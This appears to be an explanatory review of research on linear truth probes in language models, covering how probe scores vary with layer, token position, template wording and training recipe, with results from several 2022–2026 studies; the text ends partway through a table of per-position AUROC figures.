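# How truth-probe readouts from language models change with layer, token position and prompt wording

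## What a truth probe reads, and the choices it leaves open

While a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A truth probe is a small classifier that takes some of these numbers and returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether a claim is true. Researchers build such probes because models often produce false statements in the same confident wording as true ones, and because the confidence a model states ("I am 90% sure") can also be wrong. A score taken from inside the model might serve as a check on that stated confidence. But the score depends on where in the model the experimenter takes the numbers and on the words around the claim, as well as on the claim itself. The more the score changes with these choices, the less reliable it is as a check.

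Early work on truth probes appeared between December 2022 and October 2023. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a true/false direction without using labels. They required the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1, and one of the two to be close to 0. Without the second requirement, a probe could meet the first by giving every claim 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on labelled sentences. Its average accuracy on topics left out of training was 71% or 83%, depending on the model. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied LLaMA-2 models of up to 70 billion parameters and argued that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements linearly, so that a single direction separates true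 from false.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model that recurs in probe experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) calls the running total the residual stream. An experimenter can copy this total after any layer. Doing so requires access to the model's internals, so the experiments use open models, mostly small ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), for instance, uses models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters.

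Inside a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Models that generate text from left to right use causal attention, which means each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the vector at "Paris" is the same whatever country follows, so no probe could use it to determine whether the sentence is true. The vector at the final full stop can include information from the whole sentence.

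Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) measured the start of this transfer in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave five model variants arithmetic problems with either a right or a wrong number in an earlier step, and trained probes to distinguish the two versions using only the last token's vector. Before the first layer, that vector encodes only the token's identity, and the probes scored 0.500 on AUROC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After one layer, their scores were 0.38 to 0.41 higher.

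Causal attention makes it possible, but not certain, that a model represents a sentence's truth at the full stop. To test this, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada", asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE, and replaced single activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations over the city's name, the end of the statement with its full stop, or the last token of the prompt shifted the model's answer towards TRUE. They then probed the activations at the end of the statement. The pattern depended more on context in the largest LLaMA model, so the convention of probing at the full stop needs checking for each model.

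### From activation to score

A linear probe turns an activation into a score with one formula:

p = sigmoid(w·(h − m) + b)

Here h is the activation vector, m the average activation over the training claims, w a weight vector the same length as h, and b a single number. The expression inside the sigmoid is the logit, z, which can take any value. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a score between 0 and 1, with a logit of 0 giving 0.5. The vector w is the truth direction: the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score. Laboratories vary the details. Poulis and colleagues set b to zero, while Goel and colleagues also divide each number in h − m by its standard deviation.

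Logistic regression finds w and b from labelled claims by minimising the sum of −log p over the true claims and −log(1 − p) over the false ones, usually with a penalty on the length of w. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 statements about cities, with up to 4,096 numbers for each. When there are more numbers per statement than statements, some w will almost always separate the training set perfectly. Lengthening that w then keeps lowering the sum and pushes every training readout closer to 0 or 1, until the penalty or the end of training stops the growth. The training settings therefore partly determine how extreme the scores are.

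The other common recipe subtracts class averages: w is the mean activation of the true claims minus the mean activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark argued for it as follows. Suppose the claims also differ in some second feature, and that its direction in activation space is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference, which helps to sort the training claims but takes w off the truth direction. The difference of means needs no such correction, because a feature unrelated to truth is equally common in both classes and drops out in the subtraction. (To classify new data from the same source, Marks and Tegmark put the tilt back by multiplying w by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which amounts to linear discriminant analysis.)

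The two recipes, difference of means and logistic regression, sort claims about equally well in the larger models that Marks and Tegmark tested and in the medical probes from *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026). Yet they can find quite different directions. Marks and Tegmark fitted both on statements about cities, then added each direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while it judged false statements about Spanish vocabulary. Adding the difference-of-means direction closed 77% of the gap between how the model treated false and true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic direction. Because more than one direction w can sort claims well, a claim's score can depend on which recipe was used.

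### What the experimenter has to choose

Neither recipe settles which h to feed in. The experimenter decides:

- The layer. Azaria and Mitchell tried five of 32. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, picked one per model, the layer where the class averages lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each class.
- The token, or a rule for pooling several. Most experimenters take the last token. Goel and colleagues also tried the average over all tokens. Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop to the last word, because over the last word the activations sometimes grouped by the word itself, with all statements ending in "China" together, true or not.
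- The phrasing of the claim. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" 0.99 and "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" 0.05.
- The template. Poulis and colleagues compared a bare statement with one placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". This changes the final token from a full stop to a colon, so a change of template can bring in a change of token. They repeated the test with a full stop in place of the colon and found consistent results in the layers where truth becomes readable.
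- The preceding text, such as solved examples, background sentences or instructions. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their probe on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

These choices matter because probes at different layers can classify the same statement differently, and a single probe's classification can change when the statement is reworded.

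### Statement truth and answer correctness

The training label is also a choice, and it determines what the score means. If the label is statement truth, the model reads a sentence such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", which is labeled false regardless of what the model would have answered if asked. Marks and Tegmark use only statements and explicitly exclude question-and-answer pairs. If the label is answer correctness, the model answers a question and the label records whether the answer was right. This label depends on the model as well as the question, so a strong model and a weak one can get opposite labels on the same item. Stated confidence, such as "80%" attached to an answer, concerns answer correctness.

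Some probes of answers are closer to probes of statement truth, because the model only reads the answers rather than generating them. Li and colleagues used 5,918 pairs of questions and ready-made answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and Mishra and colleagues used exam answers that another model had reworded.

A probe that can judge statements in a text may not be able to judge the model's own answers. Goel and colleagues found that probes that detected a wrong number in the text with an AUROC above 0.98 fell to near chance at predicting whether that number would lead the model to a wrong final answer. They had trained the probes only to detect the number, and the probes read the prompt before any final answer existed, so a probe trained on the outcome might do better. Bao and colleagues found partial transfer in an easier setting. They trained a probe on plain factual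 statements and used it to judge trivia answers that Llama-3.1-8B had already written. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with 55.3% of all answers. By subtraction, about one in five of the rejected answers was correct. The probe is useful as a filter, but it falls far short of the near-perfect separation that such probes reach on plain factual statements.

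### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe applies the w, m and b learned in one setting to h from another. A refitted probe learns new values of all three in each setting. Changing the template or layer therefore means something different for each probe.

If a new template shifts every activation by the same vector c, a frozen probe's logit changes by w·c for every claim, so all readouts move together and keep their order. Recomputing m under the new template removes this shift. If the shift differs from claim to claim, no constant correction removes all of it, and the remainder is the interaction. Burns and colleagues reported that their probe's accuracy varied by 3.2 points across prompts, against 6.9 for the models' own answers. They centred the activations separately for each prompt, so the probe's figure already excludes uniform shifts. A frozen probe is closer to real use, where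 a developer trains a monitor once and users write as they please. High scores from probes refitted to every template show that the information is present, but one fixed probe might still miss it.

Researchers usually fit a new probe at each layer. The readouts for one claim at two layers then come from two classifiers, each with its own w, length of w and training noise. A drop from 0.88 to 0.62 between layers may reflect what the model computed in between or differences in how the two probes were fitted.

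*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), a study of reworded statements, picks the best layer on the original wording and keeps it for the reworded versions. When Mishra and colleagues moved from textbook prose to other styles, they kept the probe's weights fixed at each layer but picked the best layer again for each style, using the same items on which they report results. They found an average loss of about 0.10 AUROC, which could not have been smaller if they had kept the layer chosen on textbook prose. They defend this choice by noting that a median of eight layers performed within the error margin of the best.

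### Ranking and calibration

AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn true claim scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

A probe is well calibrated if its scores match the share of claims that turn out true, so that 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are true. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group claims into bins by score, take the gap between the average score and the share of true claims in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims. Mishra and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and treat an ECE below 0.05 as good. Bao and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of claims, so ECEs from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

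Platt scaling is the standard way to correct a probe's calibration. It replaces the logit z with a·z + c, where a and c are fitted on labelled claims kept apart from the training set. If a is positive, the claims keep their order, so AUROC does not change, but ECE can fall. The fit needs its own data, so Mishra and colleagues split their 200 held-out items for each model and style into 100 for fitting and 100 for testing, or about ten test items per bin.

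The following made-up example shows how much ranking and readout can differ. It lists the logits for two true claims and two false ones at three layers, with the readouts in brackets.

| Claim | Layer X | Layer Y | Layer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 2 (0.88) | 0.5 (0.62) | 1 (0.73) |
| B (true) | 1 (0.73) | 0.25 (0.56) | 2 (0.88) |
| C (false) | −1 (0.27) | −0.25 (0.44) | −2 (0.12) |
| D (false) | −2 (0.12) | −0.5 (0.38) | −1 (0.27) |
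| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ECE | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Every layer ranks both true claims above both false ones, so AUROC is 1 throughout. But claim A reads 0.88 at layer X, which a user would take as near certainty, and 0.62 at layer Y, which they would take as a mild leaning. The logits at Y are those at X divided by four, and if that ratio held over a larger labelled set, Platt scaling at each layer would remove the difference. The change at layer Z is harder to correct. Z matches X in AUROC and ECE, but every claim has moved by about 0.15, A and D towards 0.5 and B and C away from it. No single rescaling can undo this, because the two true claims have swapped ranks and so have the two false ones.

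Real measurements show the milder kind of divergence between AUROC, accuracy and calibration. Azaria and Mitchell applied their frozen classifier to 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b, about half of them true. The classifier called roughly 70% true, and the best cut-off was between 0.81 and 0.91, depending on the layer, rather than the expected 0.5. At layer 28, the new cut-off raised accuracy from 64% to 71%. The AUROC at that layer, 0.76, did not reveal the problem because AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. Bao and colleagues found several cases in which adding solved examples to the prompt improved a probe's accuracy but worsened its calibration, which they attributed to overconfident scores. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the model's stated confidence ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated,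 with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

The calibration of raw probe scores varies between studies. Mishra and colleagues call theirs "severely miscalibrated", whereas *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports raw ECEs of 0.014 and 0.024 for its main probes, at an AUROC of 0.81. The same paper also tried a different training loss. On the smaller of its two models, ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.027 while AUROC stayed at 0.81. This is only weak evidence that the loss affects calibration, because the 0.027 figure varied by about 0.010 between training runs and the larger model showed no such rise.

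Most experiments on layers and templates nevertheless report AUROC, sometimes with accuracy at a fixed cut-off. Poulis and colleagues score their probes by AUROC alone, and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) plots AUROC by layer. A flat curve means that the probes separate true from false claims equally well at each layer, but the score of any one claim may still change a lot between layers.

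## The same statements probed at every layer, with and without a question

The truth direction can also change between layers while AUROC stays flat. For example, probes at layers 6 and 20 may classify the same city facts equally well but disagree about every sentence that contains "not". Poulis and colleagues looked for such changes by fitting a new probe at every layer of four models and testing each probe on kinds of statement that were not in its training data. They then repeated the measurements with a question placed around the statement.

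### Nine tasks and four models

The models are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have between 26 and 42 layers. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which Poulis and colleagues cover in most detail.

| Task | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | The city of Paris is in France. | 1,594 |
| F1 | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 1,594 |
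| F2 | It is the case both that (first city fact) and (second city fact). | 1,594 |
| F3 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 2,000 |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 2,000 |
| F5 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: (six cities) | 2,000 |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1,000 |
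| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 1,000 |
| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 1,000 |

Half of the statements in each task are true. The false sums are off by 1 to 10, so the errors are not obvious. A model can solve F3, which looks like a counting task, by checking whether both cities lie in the named country, much as in F2. F4 is the first task that requires the model to count.

At each layer, the researchers trained a logistic-regression probe on the last-token activations of 70% of a task's statements and tested it on the other 30%. They compared probes by the cosine between their truth directions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They also applied trained probes, without retraining them, to a different task or template and computed the AUROC.

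### Early layers rank negated facts backwards

Probes trained on F0 sort new F0 statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, so F0 alone doesn't show which of these layers to use. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the same probes to the negated facts of F1, the AUROC between layers 4 and 10 was close to 0. At these layers the probes rank almost every false negation above almost every true one, which is far worse than guessing. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" gets a higher readout than "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The reversal disappears in the middle layers.

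The early layers probably represent something that correlates with truth only in statements without negation. Marks and Tegmark suggested "close association", since Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains a "not". They had seen a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B when they plotted statements about cities and their negations layer by layer. In early layers, true and false statements separated along opposite directions in the two sets. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and finally they were the same.

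Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed a formula that accounts for this pattern. They approximated the activation for a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P

Here μ is the average activation over the statement's dataset, which covers one topic and contains either affirmative or negated statements. The truth label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general, or polarity-invariant, truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-dependent direction t_P reverses under negation: true statements lie further along it than false ones if they are affirmative, but less far if they contain a "not". Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors by least squares, with equal numbers of statements from each topic.

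The formula implies when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. Going from false to true moves an affirmative statement's activation by 2(t_G + t_P) and a negated statement's by 2(t_G − t_P). A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements therefore has w = 2(t_G + t_P). On negated statements, its average logit for true claims exceeds that for false claims by

w·2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

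If t_P is longer than t_G, the difference is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the two vectors are equally long, the averages are equal and the probe performs close to chance. If t_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements correctly.

Poulis and colleagues measured each vector's share of the truth-related variance at every layer. Bürger and colleagues had isolated this variance by averaging the true and the false statements of each dataset separately and subtracting the dataset's mean. In early layers such as layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction has the larger share. At layer 12, the two directions have about 33% each. By layer 16, the general direction has the larger share, and the polarity-dependent direction's share is declining. With balanced data, the shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths in the formula, so the formula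 predicts a reversed ranking at layer 7, a near-chance ranking around layer 12 and a correct ranking later. The probes of Poulis and colleagues follow this order, although they were trained with logistic regression, for which the formula holds only approximately.

Truth becomes readable later and more gradually in arithmetic than in city facts. At layer 12, well after city facts become separable, a probe trained and tested on single sums reaches an AUROC of only about 0.65, and performance keeps improving into the late layers. No single layer can therefore be treated as the place where this model represents truth in general. Layer 7, for example, is late enough for plain facts but too early for negated facts and much too early for sums.

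### The case for a general truth direction

The evidence that some truth directions are general is nevertheless strong. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the two larger LLaMA-2 models, using comparisons between numbers such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven". The probes then correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary, although the two sets of statements differ in both topic and sentence form.

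Such probes might be detecting likely text instead of true text. Negated vocabulary statements help separate the two, because their truth has a correlation of −0.89 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones in data of this kind. Bao and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough classifier could find a truth direction in anything. They gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four types of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the model's real weights.

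Truth directions also influence what models output. Marks and Tegmark fitted a difference-of-means direction on city facts alone and used it to close 77% of the gap between false and true vocabulary statements. When they fitted the direction on city facts and their negations together, it closed 85%. In the formula's terms, the mixed training set cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

Bürger and colleagues found that t_G separated true from false in LLaMA3-8B with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. They then built a classifier that projects each activation onto t_G and onto a second vector that distinguishes negated from affirmative sentences. It correctly classified about 94% of statements on topics left out of training. It also worked on German translations, and it was right on 98% to 99% of number comparisons. In short role-play scenes, such as a house sale in which the agent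 knows about termites, it distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

Work with more varied data supports the same conclusion. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. Its accuracy was 82% on held-out TruthfulQA items and 54% on eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen types of task to about 70%. That is far below the accuracy on plain facts, but the test tasks included summarisation and sentence completion. The number of datasets mattered more than their size, since ten examples from each were enough for good results.

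*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why a model would learn such a direction. When true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false, a model predicts the next words better if it can tell which kind of text it is reading. A one-layer toy transformer trained on such text first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false statements linearly.

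The layer results change what can be concluded from this case, but they do not refute it. Bürger and colleagues read one layer per model, the one where true and false statements lie furthest apart: layer 12 in LLaMA3-8B, 13 in Mistral-7B, 14 in LLaMA2-13B, 16 in Gemma-7B and about 20 in Gemma-2-27B. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 is also where the shares of t_G and t_P happen to be equal. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure belongs to a transitional phase of the computation and is not a fixed property of how models represent truth. Bürger and colleagues had claimed only that there are at least two dimensions. The later layers help the case for generality in one respect, because the share of t_G grows relative to that of t_P after layer 12.

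A similar doubt applies to Bao and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topic in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But Bao and colleagues also read only one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 in the smaller ones. If a weaker model completes the change from t_P to t_G at a later layer, or if its best layer was hard to identify, the same probes might succeed at a higher layer. Only a test at every layer of Llama-2-7B could settle this.

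In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and narrow truth directions exist side by side. A probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them, so it can fail on another kind even though a direction that suits both exists. In Llama-3.3-70B, they found pairs of datasets between which probes did not transfer at all, yet one probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Bürger and colleagues had also found signs of narrow directions. After they removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false city statements but no longer worked on other topics. A failed transfer between two tasks may therefore reflect how the probe was trained, so it is only weak evidence about what the model represents.

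### Three rules for choosing a layer

Researchers who probe a single layer usually choose it by activation patching, a variance ratio or accuracy on validation data. These methods measure different things, and each can miss the reversal of negated facts.

Marks and Tegmark chose a layer by activation patching, swapping activations between their Chicago and Toronto prompts. They took the deepest layer at which activations at the end of the statement still clearly influenced the model's answer, which was layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. This rule finds activations that the answer depends on, but it requires a prompt that asks for a verdict. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on bare statements, so they used a different template to choose the layer than to train the probes. They reported that their plots looked much the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers, except for the negated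 city facts. At layer 12, the direction that separates true from false negated statements is roughly at right angles to the direction for the plain ones, and the two align in later layers.

Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both used the variance ratio, which can be computed without a verdict or a trained probe. It is the squared distance of the class averages from the overall average, divided by the spread within each class and averaged over all the numbers in the activation vector. The ratio led both teams to layer 12 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Poulis and colleagues computed it for nine tasks and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks. In Llama-2-7B, Bao and colleagues found a peak only for Spanish vocabulary.

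The ratio also gives every dimension equal weight, so it may not reflect a truth direction that accounts for little of the total variance. At layer 25, the truth direction for single sums accounts for only 1% of the variance, compared with 17% for plain city facts, yet a probe still separates true sums from false ones well. In addition, the ratio measures how far apart true and false statements are within one dataset, not the direction in which they differ. If t_G and t_P are equally long and at right angles, true and false statements are well separated in both affirmative and negated form, but a probe trained on affirmative statements is useless on negated ones.

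The most direct of the three rules is to train probes everywhere and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. Li and colleagues fitted one probe for each attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens within a layer) in every layer of LLaMA-7B. They trained on four fifths of their TruthfulQA pairs and validated on the rest. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, and the best, on head 18 of layer 14, reached 83.3%. Because this is the highest of many scores on the same validation items, it probably overstates how well that probe would do on new ones.

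Which layer is chosen depends on the validation data. On plain city facts, probes are near perfect from layer 4 onward, so validation accuracy cannot separate layer 6 from layer 20, even though the layer 6 probe gets negated statements backwards. Mishra and colleagues found that many layers tie even on harder material, so the chosen layer can change with the sample. Liu and colleagues avoided relying on one location by training a preliminary probe on each of 1,024 heads, keeping the best one or two for each of 41 validation sets, and feeding all of these to the final probe. Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B by how well probes transferred between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Selecting for transfer would have exposed the reversal at layer 6 if the data included negated statements.

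### Asking whether the statement is correct

Poulis and colleagues then tested their "Is the following correct?" template, which ends with "Answer:", and three other instructions. These asked whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE, whether the model could evaluate the statement's truthfulness, or whether it could evaluate the correctness of an arithmetic expression. Refitted probes detected truth under every template. In some cases, most clearly for F3, truth became readable at a later layer than in bare statements, or the best AUROC was lower.

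The directions changed much more than the refitted scores. In early and middle layers, the directions for bare statements and for the "Is the following correct?" template had low cosine similarity on all tasks. They were almost at right angles for the simple facts of F0 to F2, and became more similar in the last layers for the sums and the counting tasks. Directions from any two of the instructed templates were closely aligned, even though the templates were worded differently.

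A cosine near 0 is not proof that two probes disagree. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, fewer than 100 out of 8,192 in the data of Ying and colleagues, and the components of w in the remaining dimensions hardly affect any readout while still counting towards the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

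(w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

This is the correlation between the two probes' logits over the test claims. Across pairs of datasets, it accounted for 98% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one worked on the other, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues also extracted five orthogonal directions that each classified statements from all their domains well, so two probes can be orthogonal and still both be good truth probes.

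The near-zero cosines that Poulis and colleagues report may therefore exaggerate the change. But noise alone does not explain them, because the instructed templates agreed closely with one another on the same measure. The frozen probes provide better evidence. When the researchers applied probes trained on bare statements to statements inside the "Is the following correct?" template, the AUROC for F0 and F1 dropped sharply at particular layers, and for F3 to F5 it was much lower throughout. Arithmetic probes lost less, and their largest loss was on single sums at layer 12, where the probe was still weak on its own task.

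These losses are interactions, since a uniform shift would have left the AUROC unchanged. Uniform shifts may also have occurred, and Bürger and colleagues show how much these can matter between topics. Their classifier's general direction separated true from false city statements perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but the classifier still got about 200 of them wrong. It called false statements true in every case, because the cut-off learned on other topics did not suit this one.

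The question also helped some probes generalize. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums as bare expressions ranked the facts of F0 to F2 with an average AUROC of 0.96, while a probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly. With an instructed template in both training and testing, the averages rose to 1.0 for single sums and 0.96 for two-step sums. Probes trained on three-step sums improved too, except under "Is the following correct?", where they barely worked on their own task (AUROC 0.59). The arithmetic instruction helped less than the general ones. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly in transfer from the counting tasks to simple facts, so an instruction that helps transfer between two tasks in one model family may not do so in another.

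### Question, answer cue and final token

The instructed template adds a question, an answer cue and a different final token to the bare statement. Poulis and colleagues changed these one at a time.

Replacing the final colon with a full stop had little effect. The directions for "Answer:" and "Answer." were closely aligned, especially in the later layers, and equally far from the direction for bare statements. When the cue was removed, leaving "Is the following correct?" before the statement and nothing after it, the direction was again highly similar to the one for bare statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the question alone is not enough to produce the change.

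Because attention is causal, the vector at the statement's full stop is the same whether or not "Answer:" follows, provided that the tokenizer splits the text the same way. A probe on the prompt without "Answer:" is therefore equivalent to a probe on the full template that reads the statement's full stop. Within the same prompt, reading at the end of the statement gives nearly the original direction, while reading a few tokens later gives one almost at right angles to it, at least for simple facts. Most of the apparent effect of wording appears only when the probe reads a later token.

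Two further templates show that wording still matters at that later position. They keep "Answer:" but begin with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." instead of a question. Their directions also had low similarity to the bare-statement direction in most layers, though not as low as with a question about truth. With these templates, transfer between tasks looked the same as for bare statements.

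| | Read at the statement's full stop | Read after "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|
| No question about truth | The baseline | Low similarity to the baseline; transfer between tasks as in the baseline (tested with filler sentences) |
| "Is the following correct?" | High similarity to the baseline | Lowest similarity; better transfer from sums to simple facts |

The last column suggests that moving the reading past the cue is enough to change the direction, and that adding the question changes it further and produces the better transfer. Position may also partly explain why the instructed templates agree closely, because they all end with "Answer:".

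A probe may detect a different kind of information after the cue. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the last token of their own verdict prompt decode directly into words such as "true" and "TRUE", so they encode the answer the model is about to give. If the same holds for "Answer:", a probe there partly detects the model's upcoming answer. This could explain why sums and city facts share a direction once the prompt asks about correctness, since "correct" is the right reply to true statements of both kinds. It would also make the probe a less independent check on what the model then states.

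Reading the same prompt at both the statement's full stop and the final token would separate the effects of wording and position, because it varies position while holding wording fixed. A single pass through the model produces both activations. Swapping the punctuation mark does not separate the two effects, because it changes the token's identity but leaves it in the same place after the cue.

### Counting and multi-step sums

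Even with a fixed template and a late layer, truth directions fail on harder statements. At layer 25, a probe trained on F0 transfers well to F1 and F2 but poorly to the tasks that require counting. Even a probe trained on F3, which is closer to F4, scores only 0.57 on F4, barely above chance. A probe trained on F4 itself scores 0.82, so the activations contain information about whether the count is right, but the F3 probe does not detect it.

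Poulis and colleagues located the difficulty by varying the length of the list. A probe trained on the task is almost perfect with two cities, performs worse with three, and drops only slightly further with four or five. The difficulty thus begins when checking both cities no longer works and the model has to count. The drop from two to three cities appeared in all four models, and no instruction removed it.

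Arithmetic shows a similar decline. Probes trained on single sums do well on new single sums, worse on two-step sums and worse still on three-step ones. A probe trained on two-step sums scores below 0.65 on three-step sums. Part of the reason may be that an 8-billion-parameter model cannot verify (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 without writing out intermediate steps, which would leave no correct verdict for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so their results do not show whether the models could not verify the sums or the probes used the wrong direction.

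The paper lists several other limits. The harder statements are also longer, so the design cannot fully separate the effects of length and difficulty. The probes read only the final token of the prompt, whereas other experimenters read the answer token or pool several positions. Truth might be spread over several tokens or encoded in a way a linear probe cannot capture. The probes may also have learned features that merely correlate with the labels, as the early-layer probes did with polarity. The models have at most 9 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Such steps would matter most for the counting and arithmetic tasks, where the probes did worst.

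## Reading the last token, the answer token or every token

The last token is a natural place to read "The city of Paris is in France.", because the claim has just ended. In a longer reply, the claim can be far from the last token. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may name Hartford in its first sentence and then describe the city for a paragraph. The vector at the end of that paragraph may contain little about whether "Hartford" was right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared probes at several positions in such replies and found that the answer tokens usually worked best. They tested small models from 2023 and 2024, but the problem they identified affects any probe that reads free text.

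### Finding the answer in a reply

Orgad and colleagues used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They gave the models questions from ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, maths word problems and film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and let them reply at any length. They labelled each reply as correct or incorrect, leaving out refusals. A reply generally counted as correct if the right answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative.

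The exact answer tokens are those that would change the answer's correctness if someone changed them, ignoring whatever the model writes afterwards. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". If a task has only a few possible answers, simple rules find the one the model gave. For open questions, a program first searches the reply for the known right answer. If the search fails, Mistral-7B-Instruct gets the question and the reply and copies out the short answer. The program checks that the copied words occur in the reply, tries up to five times, and drops the question if no attempt works. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, the four models extracted the exact answers from their own replies 95% to 99% of the time.

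The search needs the answer key, so the program finds right answers by matching text and uses a model to find wrong ones. If the two methods mark slightly different stretches of text, a probe could learn that difference instead of correctness. Orgad and colleagues chose the search for efficiency and note that a model could extract every answer. A monitor in real use would have to work that way because it would have no answer key.

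### AUROC at each position

The researchers trained a separate logistic-regression probe at each position and used validation data to choose its layer. The table gives the AUROC for three of the ten datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), Winobias (deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to) and Math (word problems).

| Dataset | Model | End of question | Last answer token | Token after the answer | End of reply |
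|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Winobias | Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
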